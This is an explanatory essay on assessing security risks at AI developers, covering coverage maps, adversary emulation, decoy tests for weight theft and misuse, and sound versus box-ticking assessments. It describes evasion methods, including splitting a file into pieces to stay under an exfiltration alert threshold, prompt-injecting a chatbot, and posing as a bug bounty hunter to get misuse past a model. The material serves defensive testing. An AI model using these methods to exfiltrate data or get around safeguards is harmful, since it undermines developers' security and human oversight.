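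Security teams often display their defences as a coverage map. They colour each technique in the ATT&CK or ATLAS table green if they have a control or detection rule for it, yellow if they have a partial one and red if they have none. The map is useful for finding gaps and for showing a manager why a new tool might help, but it is much less useful as evidence that an attack would fail.

Suppose the exfiltration cell is green because a rule flags any transfer of more than 50 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address. A thief can send a one-terabyte file in 200 pieces of 5 gigabytes each, one an hour, and finish in a little over eight days without triggering the rule. Sending the file whole and sending it in pieces are different procedures for the same technique, and a single green cell can't show which procedures the rule would catch.

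Detecting an attack doesn't stop it, since a thief may finish before anyone reads the alert. A detection rule might also cover the main storage servers but not a researcher's test machine, or the logs it depends on might have stopped arriving. A team that marks attack techniques as covered based on product brochures won't discover these problems.

The ATLAS table doesn't include every attack. A developer could colour every cell green and still have nothing in place to detect a central router that moves work between providers, which is one of the four collector behaviours that US agencies couldn't find in ATLAS.

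NIST SP 800-53 distinguishes a control's functionality, meaning how strong its mechanism is, from its assurance, meaning how much confidence anyone can have in it. Coverage maps record functionality at best, so assurance has to come from trying the attack against the control.

### Emulating an adversary

In adversary emulation, testers follow the documented procedures of a particular adversary, rather than using whatever works as they would in an ordinary penetration test. This shows the defender how well it would do against an adversary it has reason to fear. ATT&CK grew out of a MITRE test network that was used for this kind of testing.

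Emulation is newer for attacks on AI. MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started its Secure AI project in 2024 to strengthen ATLAS with help from industry. Cunningham and Dotter reported in May 2026 that the project had added more than ten mitigations to ATLAS and helped build a knowledge graph for exploring the links between its entries. It had also produced guidance on emulation and a structure for playbooks, which are scripts that carry out an attack step by step.

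In the first scenarios, testers inject prompts into an organisation's chatbot, and they can swap in different models. At that point MITRE planned to publish the code and connect it to Caldera, its software for automating emulation, but had done neither. The sixteen companies thanked in the post are mostly banks, security vendors and large technology firms, and don't include Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. Starting with attacks on a corporate chatbot makes sense for those companies, but it doesn't help a model developer find out whether someone could steal its weights.

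The developer can build its own tests. For weight theft, it could fill a one-terabyte file with random numbers, store it with the same permissions as the real weights, and give testers an ordinary engineer's account. The useful results are how far the testers got, how long it took anyone to notice, and how much of the file had left before someone cut the connection. Because the file is a decoy, a mistake in the test doesn't put the real weights at risk.

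A test for extraction could use a dozen accounts that share two payment cards and work through one list of problems. The team should also run the detector on heavy users known to be honest, since a detector that flags everyone would flag the test accounts too. For misuse, testers could pose as bug bounty hunters, as the attacker did successfully in the Mexican case, and see whether the model or the account checks now catch it.

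Catching one attempt proves little about a defence, particularly because a model can respond differently to the same prompt. If a defence catches ten attempts out of ten, its true failure rate could still be as high as 26% (at that rate it would catch all ten about one time in twenty). If it catches thirty out of thirty, the rate could still be just under 10%. Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent, so they don't apply to thirty versions of the same trick.

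Emulation also depends on published accounts of attacks. There is no public account of how a state stole a leading model's weights, so testers have to base their procedures on thefts of other data and guess the rest. Passing such a test is good evidence that the defences work against those procedures, but weaker evidence that they would work against a state that has developed its own.

### Sound assessments and box-ticking

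A box-ticking assessment can use the same frameworks as a good one and have the same headings. The difference is easier to see in a single entry. This one is not much use to anybody:

> Threat: nation-state actors. Likelihood: high. Impact: high. Control: access management in place. Status: green.

A better entry might read:

> The risk is that a state-backed group copies our current model's weights through an engineer's account. We rate the overall likelihood as moderate, with low confidence because there is no public case at a leading developer. In September's test, we took nine hours to notice a decoy leaving the network, and by then all of it had gone. The head of infrastructure will introduce two-person approval by March. We should reassess the risk before copying the weights to a second data centre.

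The first entry would apply equally well to a bank or a hospital. The second names a person and a deadline, and a reader who disagrees with the likelihood can see why the analyst chose it. It also includes an embarrassing test result, which is a good sign. If every test in a report passed, the tests may have been too easy, or somebody may have left out the failures.

Another good test is to ask what the company did differently because of the assessment. It may have bought nothing and accepted the risk, which is legitimate if someone with the authority to do so understood the rating and wrote down the reasons. It is a bad sign if the company chose its controls first and the analyst then found threats to match them.

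Ratings also go out of date. NIST makes maintenance the last step of a risk assessment and recommends monitoring the adversary's capability, intent and targeting for changes. Most novices using a 2025 chatbot failed the harder hacking exercises in RAND's study, but a coding agent solved them all in 2026. A developer that rated criminals' capability as Low in 2025 and has reused that rating since then has not accounted for this change.
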